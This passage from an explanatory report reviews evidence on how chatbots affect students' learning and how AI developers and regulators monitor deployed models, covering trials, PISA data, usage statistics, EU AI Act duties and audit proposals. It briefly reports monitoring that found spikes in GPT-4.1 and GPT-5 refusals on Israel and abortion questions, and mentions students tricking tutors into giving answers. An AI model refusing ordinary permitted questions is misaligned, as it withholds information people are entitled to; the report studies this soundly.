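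These are scenarios, and the authors did not estimate how likely each one is. Their work could not influence the launch because it began on 22 January 2026, just as students were about to get the app, and ended on 30 June. Their first recommendation is to judge the app by whether it supports deep learning, students' all-round development and teachers' professionalism. They also want the risks and the programme's impact reassessed regularly.

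The Tartu trial can check only a few of the 12 risks. Its tests and logs might show whether students learn less or give up sooner, and the right questions might show whether they withdraw from their classmates. A price rise or a service failure would hit every school on the same day, so comparisons between groups of students would miss it. They would also miss a gradual shift in values or in the quality of students' Estonian if every version of the app had the same effect. Estonia needs a different kind of monitoring for these risks. The Institute of the Estonian Language has begun to provide some of it by testing language models directly on their Estonian, their knowledge of the culture and their safety.

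## Students' own use of chatbots

Estonia's rollout had a start date and a list of participating schools. In most countries, students started using chatbots without any programme, so researchers had no launch date to base a comparison on, and within three years few non-users remained.

### What PISA 2025 found

The broadest evidence comes from the OECD's 2025 PISA tests, which were taken by more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies and came with a questionnaire that covered AI. The OECD reports that, on average across its member countries, 46% of students used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the results, reports that only 14% never or almost never used one for any of the schoolwork purposes in the questionnaire.

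| How students use chatbots | Science score compared with non-users |
|---|---|
| To summarise texts, draft writing or research a topic | About 20 points lower |
| "To help me learn", twice a month or less | Lower |
| "To help me learn", weekly | About the same |
| "To help me learn", almost every day | Lower |

A 20-point gap is roughly 0.2 SD, and the OECD equates it with a year of schooling. The OECD says the pattern does not necessarily mean that AI lowers scores, but newspapers could easily report it as "AI sets students back a year".

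### Explanations that fit the same scores

Students decided for themselves whether to use AI, so the comparison between users and non-users suffers from selection bias. In an invented example, half of all students are strong and average 540 points, the other half average 440, and chatbots have no effect on anyone's score. If 20% of the strong students and 10% of the weak ones avoid chatbots, non-users average 507 points and users 487, a 20-point gap due entirely to which students chose to use chatbots.

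Several explanations fit the real data:

- Students who let a chatbot summarise and draft for them lose practice at the skills the test measures. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has reported that many college students appear to use AI to get answers, according to FutureEd.
- Students who find schoolwork hard turn to chatbots more often, so low scores lead to AI use.
- Something else, such as boredom, lack of time or a weak teacher, both lowers scores and makes a chatbot attractive.
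- Low-scoring school systems adopted AI faster in the hope of catching up, as the OECD suggests.
- Students who rush through the questionnaire tick boxes carelessly and also do badly on the test. Some of them would end up among the occasional users.

Students who never use AI for schoolwork score higher, even though they tend to come from poorer families. Family background therefore doesn't explain their lead, and the income gap may hide part of it.

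Harm from chatbots alone doesn't easily explain the results for "to help me learn", because using one twice a month would then have to do more damage than using one every week. It seems more likely that weekly users are a different kind of student. For example, they report the highest motivation to learn. Chatbots could still do harm as well, and that harm could be larger or smaller than 20 points.

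PISA's figures on computers have the same problem. Schools in OECD countries went from six computers for every ten students in 2012 to nine in 2025, and within the average country the number of computers per student has no association with science scores. After the OECD adjusted for family background, more computers were associated with lower scores in 12 school systems and higher scores in 14. The lack of an average association could mean that computers make no difference, or that governments send more of them to struggling schools, which would hide a benefit. A lottery removed this ambiguity for one programme in Peru, which showed no gain. Nobody has run a lottery for chatbots across a whole country. The long decline in US scores does not help identify their effect, because it began around 2013, years before ChatGPT.

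### Maths practice in a Turkish high school

Experiments can separate the effect of a chatbot from differences between the students who use it and those who don't. The best known is reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025). In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a large Turkish high school had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book test on very similar problems.

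The classes differed only in what they used during practice. Some had their textbook and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT running on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but came with the correct solutions, a list of common mistakes and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

| Practice with | Average practice score | Average test score, without AI |
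|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered later test scores by 17%, or about 0.2 standard deviations (plausible range 0.04 to 0.35). GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and left test scores unchanged. A school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that both tools worked. Students also misjudged the effects. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the test.

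GPT Base could have done harm by giving wrong answers or by giving answers at all. The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* tests the first possibility. GPT-4 answered each practice problem ten times, and 51% of its answers were right. On problems that it always got right, GPT Base raised practice scores by 36 percentage points, compared with 14 overall, and the loss on the test was 3.5 points, compared with 5.4 overall. About two thirds of the harm therefore remains when the model makes no mistakes, which supports the researchers' view that students used it as a crutch. But the 3.5-point loss could be due to chance, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that GPT Base did harm.

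The experiment took place in one school, covered about 15% of a semester's maths, and tested students straight after they practised. It is strong evidence that students can perform better with a chatbot while learning less, but it provides little evidence about students who have had a chatbot for three years and have perhaps learned when not to use it.

### After-school English in Nigeria

A World Bank trial in Benin City, reported in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), found a large gain with the same model. The researchers invited first-year senior secondary students at nine public schools to an after-school English programme. About half were interested, and a lottery gave places to 657 of the 1,328 who entered. In June and July 2024, these students could attend twelve 90-minute sessions, working in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that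 then ran on GPT-4. Teachers kept the pairs on task and supplied the opening prompt, which set the chatbot up as a tutor.

On a pencil-and-paper test six weeks later, students who had won a place scored 0.31 SD higher than those who had not. That test also covered knowledge of AI and digital skills, which the other students had little reason to learn. The gain in English alone was 0.24 SD, and it was 0.21 SD on the school's end-of-year English exam, which covered far more than the programme did.

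The students who lost the lottery got no extra sessions. The result therefore combines the effect of the chatbot with that of up to 18 hours of supervised English, a teacher in the room and a partner to work with, any of which might have helped without AI. De Simone and colleagues' claim that the six weeks produced one and a half to two years of ordinary learning applies to all of these together. A comparison group that spent the same hours with a textbook would have separated the chatbot's effect from the rest.

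Many students also missed the final test, which 64% of the lottery's winners took but only 50% of the losers. The researchers checked how much this could affect the estimate with Lee bounds, a method that removes the surplus test-takers from the larger group, first from the top of the scores and then from the bottom. The estimate stayed positive both times. It is more sensitive to one large school, without which the overall gain falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD and is only marginally significant. San Martin and Sajid (2025), who checked the paper for the World Bank, reproduced every table and figure from the data. This makes calculation errors unlikely but does not solve the problem of missing test scores.

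The least credible number is the forecast that a full school year of sessions would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 SD. It assumes that students would learn as much in the seventieth session as in the seventh. By comparison, the median gain in randomized trials of education in poorer countries is 0.10 SD.

### The trials of 2026

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone that avoided the problem of extra hours. Google researchers and Fab AI randomly assigned 48 maths classes in 12 junior secondary schools, with 1,763 students, to two groups. Half the classes used Guided Learning, a mode of the Gemini chatbot that asks questions instead of giving solutions, in two of their four weekly maths lessons. The others had their usual lessons, and their teachers received the same training. After eight weeks, students with Gemini scored 0.26 SD higher, with a range of 0.03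 to 0.49. An outside company wrote and ran the tests, which matters because Google was evaluating its own product.

Google also reports a gain of 0.38 SD for students who reached the intended 12 hours, which Google DeepMind (2026) announced as roughly 1.8 to 2.5 years of progress. The figure comes from the formula for the effect on users, but it counts only students who reached 12 hours as users, and so assumes that students who did 11 hours gained nothing. Google's own estimate of 0.016 SD an hour implies a gain of about 0.19 SD for 12 hours, which is more believable.

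The largest trial in universities (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*) reached a similar result by letting instructors design the AI tools. It enrolled 55 classes with 7,200 students, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and operations. A lottery decided which classes got the tools immediately and which got them a term later. Instructors built what they thought their students needed, such as practice tutors and simulated business clients. On exams without AI, mostly on paper, scores rose by 0.32 SD, with a range of 0.06 to 0.59. Attendance, coursework activity and course ratings did not change.

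Li and colleagues credit the freedom they gave instructors, in contrast to tools imposed from above. They may be right, but the trial didn't test this explanation because no class received a standard chatbot. Most of the instructors also made students attempt a problem before seeing an answer, much as GPT Tutor did in Turkey. The researchers dropped classes whose curriculum or exams changed during the study. They had registered this rule in advance, but instructors who build an AI tool may be more likely to change their exams, so dropping those classes could bias the comparison.

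Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the non-profit Khan Academy, did less well in ordinary schools over a longer period. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) randomly assigned grades in 18 Tennessee middle schools to use it in existing remedial maths sessions during 2024–25 and 2025–26. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about what studies of Khan Academy without the AI tutor would predict. Limited use may explain the result. In the second year, almost every student tried Khanmigo, but the typical student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of all messages, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

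*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in a trial with 770 high school students, software that used students' chats and work to choose the next problem raised end-of-semester exam scores by 0.15 SD. The chatbot itself was not personalized. The gain seems to have come from students practising more, so low engagement helps to explain it.

None of these trials tested what most students do, which is to open a general chatbot when an assignment is due. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, came closest. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote a timed essay, some with off-the-shelf AI and some without, and then all took tests without it. Those who had used AI scored higher, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and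 faded for those who had it write for them. Students chose how to use the AI rather than being randomly assigned, so this difference may arise because keener students chose to use it as a tutor.

Both groups used unrestricted chatbots, but the Turkish students did worse and these undergraduates did better, perhaps because their tasks differed. Students miss out on practice when a chatbot solves their practice problems, but they have more time to read when it speeds up an essay. Contractor and Reyes found that students moved time from writing to reading and searching.

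### Bans, outages and release dates

Experiments are small and short. A natural experiment uses an event outside the researchers' control that changes some people's access to a technology but not others', ideally for reasons unrelated to those people's results. For chatbots, these events are bans, outages and differences in when a tool became available.

School bans are the most common basis for estimating how chatbots affect students and the least useful, because schools and ministries don't impose them at random. In PISA 2025, students at schools that forbid phones score about 4 points lower than similar students elsewhere. The OECD suggests that struggling school systems may be more likely to introduce bans. Comparisons are biased in the same way when a school forbids chatbots because its students' essays have become suspiciously good.

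A ban by a privacy regulator gives a much better comparison. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority took action against OpenAI, which then blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. The dispute had nothing to do with school results, almost nobody expected it, and neighbouring countries kept their access. For example, a maths website might set homework and a weekly supervised quiz for students in both Italy and Spain.

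| Average score | Before the block | During the block | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework, Italy | 70.0 | 68.5 | −1.5 |
| Homework, Spain | 72.0 | 72.5 | +0.5 |
| Quiz, Italy | 60.0 | 61.5 | +1.5 |
| Quiz, Spain | 62.0 | 62.5 | +0.5 |

By difference-in-differences, the block lowered homework scores by 2 points and raised quiz scores by 1. To get from the block to the chatbot, researchers need to know how much it changed use. Say that the share of students using ChatGPT each week fell from 30% to 15% in Italy and rose from 30% to 35% in Spain. The block then reduced use by 20 percentage points, and

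effect of use on quiz score = +1 ÷ (−0.20) = −5 points

while the effect on homework is −2 ÷ (−0.20) = +10 points. Chatbot users in this example hand in better work and know less.

Each step could introduce error. Italians could get round the block by switching to another chatbot or using a VPN, which hides a user's location. If total use fell by only 10 points, the same quiz scores would imply an effect of −10. Rising use in Spain, the comparison group, also distorts the estimate. Easter fell on 9 April that year, so the schools were closed for part of the block.

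Even a clean estimate would only measure the effect of taking a chatbot away from a student who has relied on it for months, which differs from the effect of never having had one. She may struggle at first and then recover, and four weeks could be too short to see the recovery.

Outages are shorter still. When a chatbot fails for a few hours, researchers can compare places where it was a school afternoon with places where it was night. This can show how much students rely on the chatbot for homework, but an afternoon is too short to measure any change in their maths skills, and students can switch to a rival product.

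Chatbots reached some countries and languages later than others, and this staggered rollout allows comparisons over a longer period. But official release dates are a weak measure of use. Companies and governments also delayed releases for reasons, such as language or regulation, that may be related to how schools were doing.

### Results that expire

OpenAI now offers GPT-6.2 and Google offers Gemini 4. No trial here used either.

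| Trial | Model or tool | When students used it | Distance from today's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | GPT-4 | Autumn 2023 | Two generations, three years |
| Nigeria | GPT-4, through Copilot | June–July 2024 | Two generations, over two years |
| Tennessee | Khanmigo, launched on GPT-4 in 2023 | 2024–26 | The tutor itself has since changed |
| 19 universities | Tools built by instructors | Spring 2025 to spring 2026 | At least half a year |
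| Sierra Leone | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | October–December 2025 | One generation, one year |

How much this matters depends on why a tool helped or harmed. The Turkish result is partly out of date because today's models seldom get school maths wrong. Students with unrestricted access would probably get much higher practice scores now, but it is less clear that they would learn more, since a more accurate chatbot is also easier to depend on. The Tennessee result looks more likely to hold, because a better tutor does not help a student who never writes to it. When Khan Academy made the chat window open by default in January 2026, students wrote no more often than before.

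*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in effects between model versions, which is a reason to worry less. This may be because the tasks in the studies rarely needed more than the older models could do. But the studies may have missed a real difference, and the meta-analysis compares systems such as ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, so it provides no evidence about models that can do a whole term's coursework.

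The comparison group also goes out of date. In the Turkish experiment, students without the tool had a textbook. Outside a supervised classroom, such students would now have a free chatbot better than the one tested. Estonia's researchers face the same problem.

One answer is to run faster trials. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), which tested an AI tutor for the science exams that students in England take at 16, argues for short randomized trials that can keep up with a changing product. Google took this approach in Sierra Leone and let the model change partway through, reasoning that any school would use the latest version. The 0.26 SD effect it measured is therefore an average over six weeks with one model and three with another, and no one knows which model contributed more.

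An eight-week trial gives quick results but cannot show whether students still know the maths a year later. Oreopoulos and Low followed their students for two school years, but by the time they published, in August 2026, Khan Academy had redesigned Khanmigo to start automatically during practice.

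## How frontier models are monitored after release

School trials often lag behind the products they test, but developers continuously collect evidence on their current models because conversations with their chatbots pass through their own servers. Outsiders see only a small part of this evidence. It might measure four different things: access, use, effect and harm (bad outcomes that somebody noticed).

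### What practitioners find difficult

NIST, the US government's standards agency, asked people who run and test AI systems how they monitor them. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), its staff held three online workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. The listed attendance adds up to 216 (33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium), but the paper gives the total as over 250. Two reviewers sorted the comments and paper excerpts into six categories. Three language models helped draft an early version of the categories from the abstracts of the first 23 papers.

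| Category | Question | What it might mean for a school chatbot (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Does it still get fractions right after an update? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Did it fail the evening before an exam? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent and of high quality? | Do students notice its mistakes? |
| Security | Can attackers or misusers exploit it? | Can a student trick a tutor into giving answers? |
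| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Does the company handle pupils' data legally? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do students learn more or less? |

Effects on learning belong in the last row, where workshop attendees were still asking how to define impact. Rao and colleagues also excluded adoption, economic trends and society-wide indicators to keep the work manageable.

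Attendees complained that they had no trusted standards for monitoring, few reliable reference answers to check a model against, and little insight into who was using a system, including whether they were children. Tracking the same measure for a long time costs money, and customers rarely ask for it. Employers also cannot see what staff do with AI on personal accounts, much as schools cannot see what students do on their phones. These are practitioners' opinions from mid-2025, so they are good evidence of what people found hard but not of how well any company monitors its models.

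### Classifying conversations that nobody reads

To study use without reading private conversations, developers have language models sort them. OpenAI sets out its procedure in the documentation for Signals, its public data series on ChatGPT:

1. It samples 100,000 messages a month from consumer accounts.
2. Software removes names and other identifying details.
3. A language model answers set questions about each message, such as whether it is probably part of someone's job, what it is about, and whether the user is asking for information, requesting a task or just expressing something.
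4. OpenAI counts the messages in each category, adds random noise to the counts and publishes the resulting shares.

The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the published figures can reveal about any one message:

P(figures, with the message) ≤ e^ε × P(figures, without it) + δ

OpenAI sets ε at 2 and δ close to zero. Including a particular message can therefore make any set of published figures at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the allowance δ. Sampling also adds protection, so OpenAI needs less noise than it would if it counted every message. The guarantee covers single messages, so it is weaker for a person who sent hundreds.

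Sampling also limits precision. A topic with a 28% share has a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points in the full sample, but about 3 points in a US state that contributes 200 messages.

Anthropic does much the same for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude. For the January edition, it asked Claude questions about anonymized transcripts, including whether each one served personal, educational or work purposes, so the labels are inferences (Anthropic, 2026). Rao and colleagues cite the developers of Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations, who acknowledge that it cannot determine what a user intended. A student who requests an essay on the French Revolution may want to hand it in or to compare it with her own, and her message could look the same either way.

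### What the usage figures show

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) now covers July 2024 to September 2026. Practical advice is the largest category of ChatGPT requests, at 28.1%, while writing has fallen from 34% to 21% and coding help to 4.6% (Rijo, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, 2026). Work-related requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of the total (Rijo, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, 2026).

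The fall in work's share of messages doesn't necessarily mean that people are using ChatGPT less for work. If the total number of messages had doubled over the same period, work messages would have grown by a quarter. The data also leave out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and some work has probably moved to both. OpenAI warns that Signals likely understates business and technical use.

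The omissions are more serious for research on schools. According to its February 2026 documentation, OpenAI samples only accounts with a declared age of at least 18. It also counts tutoring as practical advice, together with how-to questions, creative ideas and fitness tips. The published topic shares therefore cannot show how much school pupils use ChatGPT to study, so researchers still depend on surveys such as PISA's.

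Anthropic (2026) replaced its earlier seven-day samples with continuous sampling, which records use almost as it happens. Its June report shows that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Researchers could use data this detailed to see when students turn to a chatbot before an exam. Of the conversations that Claude classified as coursework, 21% mainly produced a document or report and 20% an explanation, but the logs do not show what the student did with either.

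The June report also links usage data to survey answers. Anthropic surveyed a random sample of Claude users, sampled up to 20 recent sessions from each person who replied, and excluded people with fewer than five. Of the roughly 9,700 people left, 68% said they learned more with AI. The share was about the same among people who handed whole tasks to Claude and those who worked with it step by step.

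Anthropic notes that these are self-assessments and do not rule out a loss of skill. That caution is justified, because the Turkish students who learned less with an ordinary chatbot did not notice. The respondents are also unusual, since about 30% work in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% are women.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) comes closer to examining effects. In 66 interviews, people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. They are well placed to explain why they stopped recruiting for a particular job. But without comparing these companies with similar ones that do not use AI, nobody can tell how much hiring would have slowed anyway.

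### Misuse and incidents

Developers also screen conversations for forbidden uses, close accounts and publish some of the cases. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which hackers used Claude against about thirty organizations. It attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. Such cases show that a kind of misuse happens, but not how common it is. If a company closes 1,000 accounts in one quarter and 2,000 in the next, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have caught 50% of the culprits instead of 25%. Account closures also don't cover people who run downloaded models on their own computers.

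Usage samples cannot fill this gap because they are far too small to measure rare events. If one message in a million sought help with a serious crime, OpenAI's monthly sample would contain such a message about once every ten months.

Outside the AI companies, the OECD, the non-profit Partnership on AI and MIT each run a public database or tracker of AI incidents. Rao and colleagues report that each database uses its own criteria, and workshop attendees said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A rising count can therefore reflect more harm, more users or more news coverage.

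Incident reports also miss small harms spread across many people. Suppose a chatbot lowered the maths scores of a million students by 0.1 SD. No student or teacher would notice such a small drop, so no one would report it. Researchers found losses of this size during the pandemic by comparing large groups of students.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some monitoring. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, cite Article 72, on monitoring after a product reaches the market, and Article 73, on serious incidents. Both apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that marks exams or decides admissions.

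Developers of frontier models have separate duties under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that this category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, track serious incidents, and report them without undue delay. Under the Act's timetable, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. Under the same timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026.

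A code of practice, published in July 2025, spells out how a provider can comply. Signing is voluntary; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused. Signatories promise to keep collecting information on their riskiest models after release and to give independent evaluators free access to them. The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

| Incident | Deadline after the company learns of it |
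|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as stolen model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, for example to health or property | 15 days |

The reports go to the Commission's AI Office, so regulators learn of harms that the public may not hear about. The code also requires providers to deal with the risk of harmful manipulation, which could include political manipulation. But the incident rules suit sudden, visible events, and a slow decline in what students learn would probably never count as a serious incident.

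### Joining records of use to records of impact

Stein and colleagues argue that governments should connect three kinds of information that different organizations hold.

| Information | Who usually has it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Integration and model use | Companies that host models | Volume of use by industry or region, minutes of downtime |
| Application use | Companies that build apps on the models | Share of requests for therapy or for screening job applications |
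| Impacts and incidents | Statistical offices, regulators, incident databases | Employment rates, reported harms |

If records of software use showed that many employers screened applicants with the same two systems, and discrimination complaints rose at those employers, a regulator would know which systems to test. Either kind of record would be less useful alone, because the regulator needs both to link the complaints to particular software.

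Stein and colleagues base their proposal on practices in other industries. The US Food and Drug Administration combines population-level data on medicines with the observations of individual doctors, and can add a warning label or withdraw a drug. Britain's statistics office receives aggregated data from payment companies. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments could begin with voluntary requests and later make them compulsory. With voluntary requests, the companies that cooperate may differ from those that do not.

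They overstate what the joined data would prove when they write that researchers could infer causal connections between observed impacts and AI use. Regions that use more AI are likely to be richer, younger or better educated, so comparing them with other regions risks the same selection bias as comparing heavy and light users of Zearn. The joined records would still be valuable, because they would provide the dates and amounts of use that a better study design needs.

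Since 2024, companies have published more about how people use their models, but they still mostly don't link use to impacts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026), released in October, comes closest. It covers 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, and OpenAI invites researchers to match the data with economic indicators. However, OpenAI publishes shares of messages and country rankings, not the number of messages. Two countries where 5% of work messages concern teaching materials could differ tenfold in messages per teacher, so a dose-response study would lack a measure of how much people used ChatGPT.

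Governments have moved more slowly. Merlin Stein, by then at the UK AI Security Institute, reviewed a draft of the NIST report, but the report excluded adoption and social indicators, which are much of what he and his colleagues wanted to connect. The EU now collects reports of serious incidents, only one part of the proposal.

### Answers that nobody kept

Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in August, also point out that outsiders cannot find out what a chatbot would have answered last month to a question they didn't ask at the time. A historian can look up what newspapers printed before an election, but a researcher in 2028 who has the votes and exam results from 2026 will not be able to look up what chatbots told voters or students that year.

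Running the old model again would not solve this, even if the company still offered it. Answers vary by chance and depend on hidden instructions, safety filters, web search results and what the chatbot remembers about the user. Companies can change most of these without announcing a new model.

Metaxa and Engler propose asking models the same questions at regular intervals and storing the replies. Their system, AI Watchman, does this weekly on hundreds of topics. In August 2025, during the war in Gaza, it recorded what may have been a substantial rise in GPT-4.1's refusals on questions about Israel. A month later, while Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose and then returned to normal within a week. Metaxa and Engler say such patterns may reflect company decisions but do not prove it. The timing alone is weak evidence, since with hundreds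 of topics some changes will coincide with the news by chance.

The method is expensive because each question has to be repeated to get a reliable result. Metaxa and Engler recommend 15 to 25 repeats. If a model refuses a question half the time, 20 repeats give a refusal rate with a standard error of 11 percentage points, so a single question can reveal only large changes. A modest programme that put 300 questions to 10 models every week, with 20 repeats, would need more than three million answers a year in one language. Metaxa and Engler want companies to offer researchers cheaper access and legislators to protect researchers from lawsuits.

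Storing a model's answers to standard questions raises no privacy problem, because the answers contain no user's private data. However, they show only what the model tells a researcher with no history on the service. Any record of what it told a particular 16-year-old would be in the company's logs.

### Who can see the raw data

| Source | What it measures | Who can see the raw data |
|---|---|---|
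| OpenAI's Signals | Use | OpenAI's automated systems; outsiders can download shares and rankings |
| Anthropic's Economic Index | Use, and users' opinions of effects | Anthropic's automated systems; outsiders get summaries |
| Anthropic's company interviews | Effects as customers describe them | Anthropic |
| Developers' misuse reports | Harm the developer detected | The developer |
| Public incident databases | Harm that became known | Largely anyone, since most reports come from public sources |
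| Incident reports under EU law | Serious harm | The provider and regulators |
| AI Watchman | Models' answers to standard questions | The researchers who run it |

Access is the easiest of the four to measure, using counts of accounts and users. The table includes many sources on use and some on harm, but none of its sources estimates an effect by comparing users with similar people who don't have the model.

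The companies have reasons not to share the raw data. Users tell chatbots about medical worries and family quarrels, and OpenAI describes its policy as "We share patterns, not people". Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing. Figures on use by industry or country would help competitors, and details of successful misuse could help others copy it.

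Researchers answer that companies also avoid criticism this way. Drawing on two decades of social media research, Metaxa and Engler argue that academics cannot rely on technology companies for data, because access came and went as the companies changed their rules. Some NIST workshop attendees similarly complained that companies have few incentives to report incidents.

Privacy is a strong reason for AI companies to withhold conversations, but a weak reason to withhold the number of messages sent from a large country, which reveals nothing about any individual. Commercial secrecy more likely explains why they withhold those totals. Governments could ask for them in confidence, as Britain's statistics office does with payment data.

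*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts verify developers' safety claims using non-public information, including models' internal workings, governance records and interviews with staff. Like financial auditors, they could examine confidential material and then publish their conclusions. They could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a non-disclosure agreement, or have an AI system summarize it.

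The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice, and they want the leading developers to reach the next level soon, where auditors would have more access and look at the whole organization. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that. Audit findings would expire when a model or its safeguards changed, and automatic checks would run between audits.

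Many details remain open, especially who pays the auditors, since those who depend on a developer's fees have a reason to please it. Several of the proposal's many contributors work for organizations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more auditing. That does not make the argument wrong, and self-assessment has a poor record in other industries.

Audits would help most with misuse and incidents. An auditor could test how many forbidden requests a company's filters catch, which would let readers interpret the number of accounts it closes. Brundage and colleagues also list addiction to AI as a risk to audit. But an audit could not establish whether a chatbot weakens students' maths, because the company's files do not contain the students' test scores.

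## Which evaluation designs carry over to frontier models

Researchers need a comparison group to estimate how a model affects its users, and a developer can create one more easily than an education ministry can. The developer controls when each account gets a new model, so it can randomly choose which accounts get it later. The studies of laptops, school closures and chatbots suggest six designs for evaluating a model release.

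| Design | What happens at a release | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Random order of access | A lottery decides which accounts, schools or firms get the model first | Those still waiting |
| Holdout group | A small random share of users stays on the previous model for months | Users of the old model |
| Randomized encouragement | Everyone gets the model, and a random half also gets a reminder or training | People who got no reminder |
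| Staggered release by country | Countries get the model on different dates | Countries still waiting |
| Baseline before launch | Researchers test or survey people before the release | None of its own |
| Link to administrative records | Researchers join data on use to exam, tax or health records | None of its own |

The last two designs supply the "before" figures and the outcomes that the first four need.

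### Choosing by lottery who goes first

When Microsoft began selling Copilot, the AI assistant in its Office programs, each company could buy at most 300 licences. Because most employees had to go without, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) could assign access by lottery in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, as Peru did among its rural schools. They followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months. Workers who won a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. Those who became regular users because of the licence, opening Copilot in at least half of the weeks, saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of their usual email time. Time in meetings did not change.

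Some workers who lost the lottery got licences anyway, and everyone could already use ChatGPT. The estimates therefore measure what Copilot added to the tools workers already had. A lottery for a new frontier model could, at most, measure what that model adds to existing tools.

When releasing a new model, a developer could randomly assign each account to a fortnight in which it gets access. Four waves would give researchers six weeks in which some users had the model and others were waiting. Studies of effects on learning should randomize whole schools rather than individual accounts, because classmates share answers.

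Companies that run such lotteries often end them quickly. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a trial of an AI customer service system with 647 workers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. The treatment period lasted 17 days, and all workers got the system the next day. That is long enough to measure how fast workers close a chat, but far too short to see whether they forget how to handle one alone. Workers may also need more than 17 days to settle into using a tool. In another trial at Alibaba, 17.9% of workers with access to an AI assistant never used it and 6.2% used it in every chat, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026).

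### Keeping some users on the old model

A holdout group can last longer than a queue because its members have no scheduled date for getting access. A developer might keep 1% of accounts on the previous model for six months, then compare them with accounts on the new one. Software companies routinely run similar comparisons, called A/B tests, but these usually last days or weeks and measure outcomes such as clicks.

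These outcomes can mislead when users adapt to the model. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an invented example in which 100 users of an old model and 100 users of a new one ask for help with a routine email. Both models write a usable draft 90% of the time, but the new model's drafts are excellent far more often. Users who get an excellent draft return with a difficult request, and those who get a merely usable one return with another routine request.

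| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Success on difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Second-round requests, routine / difficult | 80 / 10 | 10 / 80 |
| Second-round success rate | 83% | 72% |
| Average of both rounds | 87% | 81% |

The new model is at least as good as the old one at everything, but it has a lower success rate because its users trust it with harder work. A fixed set of test questions would rank the new model higher. Conversely, users who learned from the old model not to bother with certain requests may not discover for weeks that the new one can handle them.

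A school study can avoid this problem by giving both groups the same exam without AI, so that the outcome doesn't depend on what each student chose to ask it.

Outsiders can sometimes create a holdout group without the company's help. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, paid about 1,000 people to install a browser extension for two weeks. For a random group, the extension hid the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. When the summaries appeared, they cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% (PPC Land gives 39.8% from a later revision). This works because a browser can hide part of a web page, but outsiders cannot easily switch a phone app back to last month's model.

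### Will people still go without?

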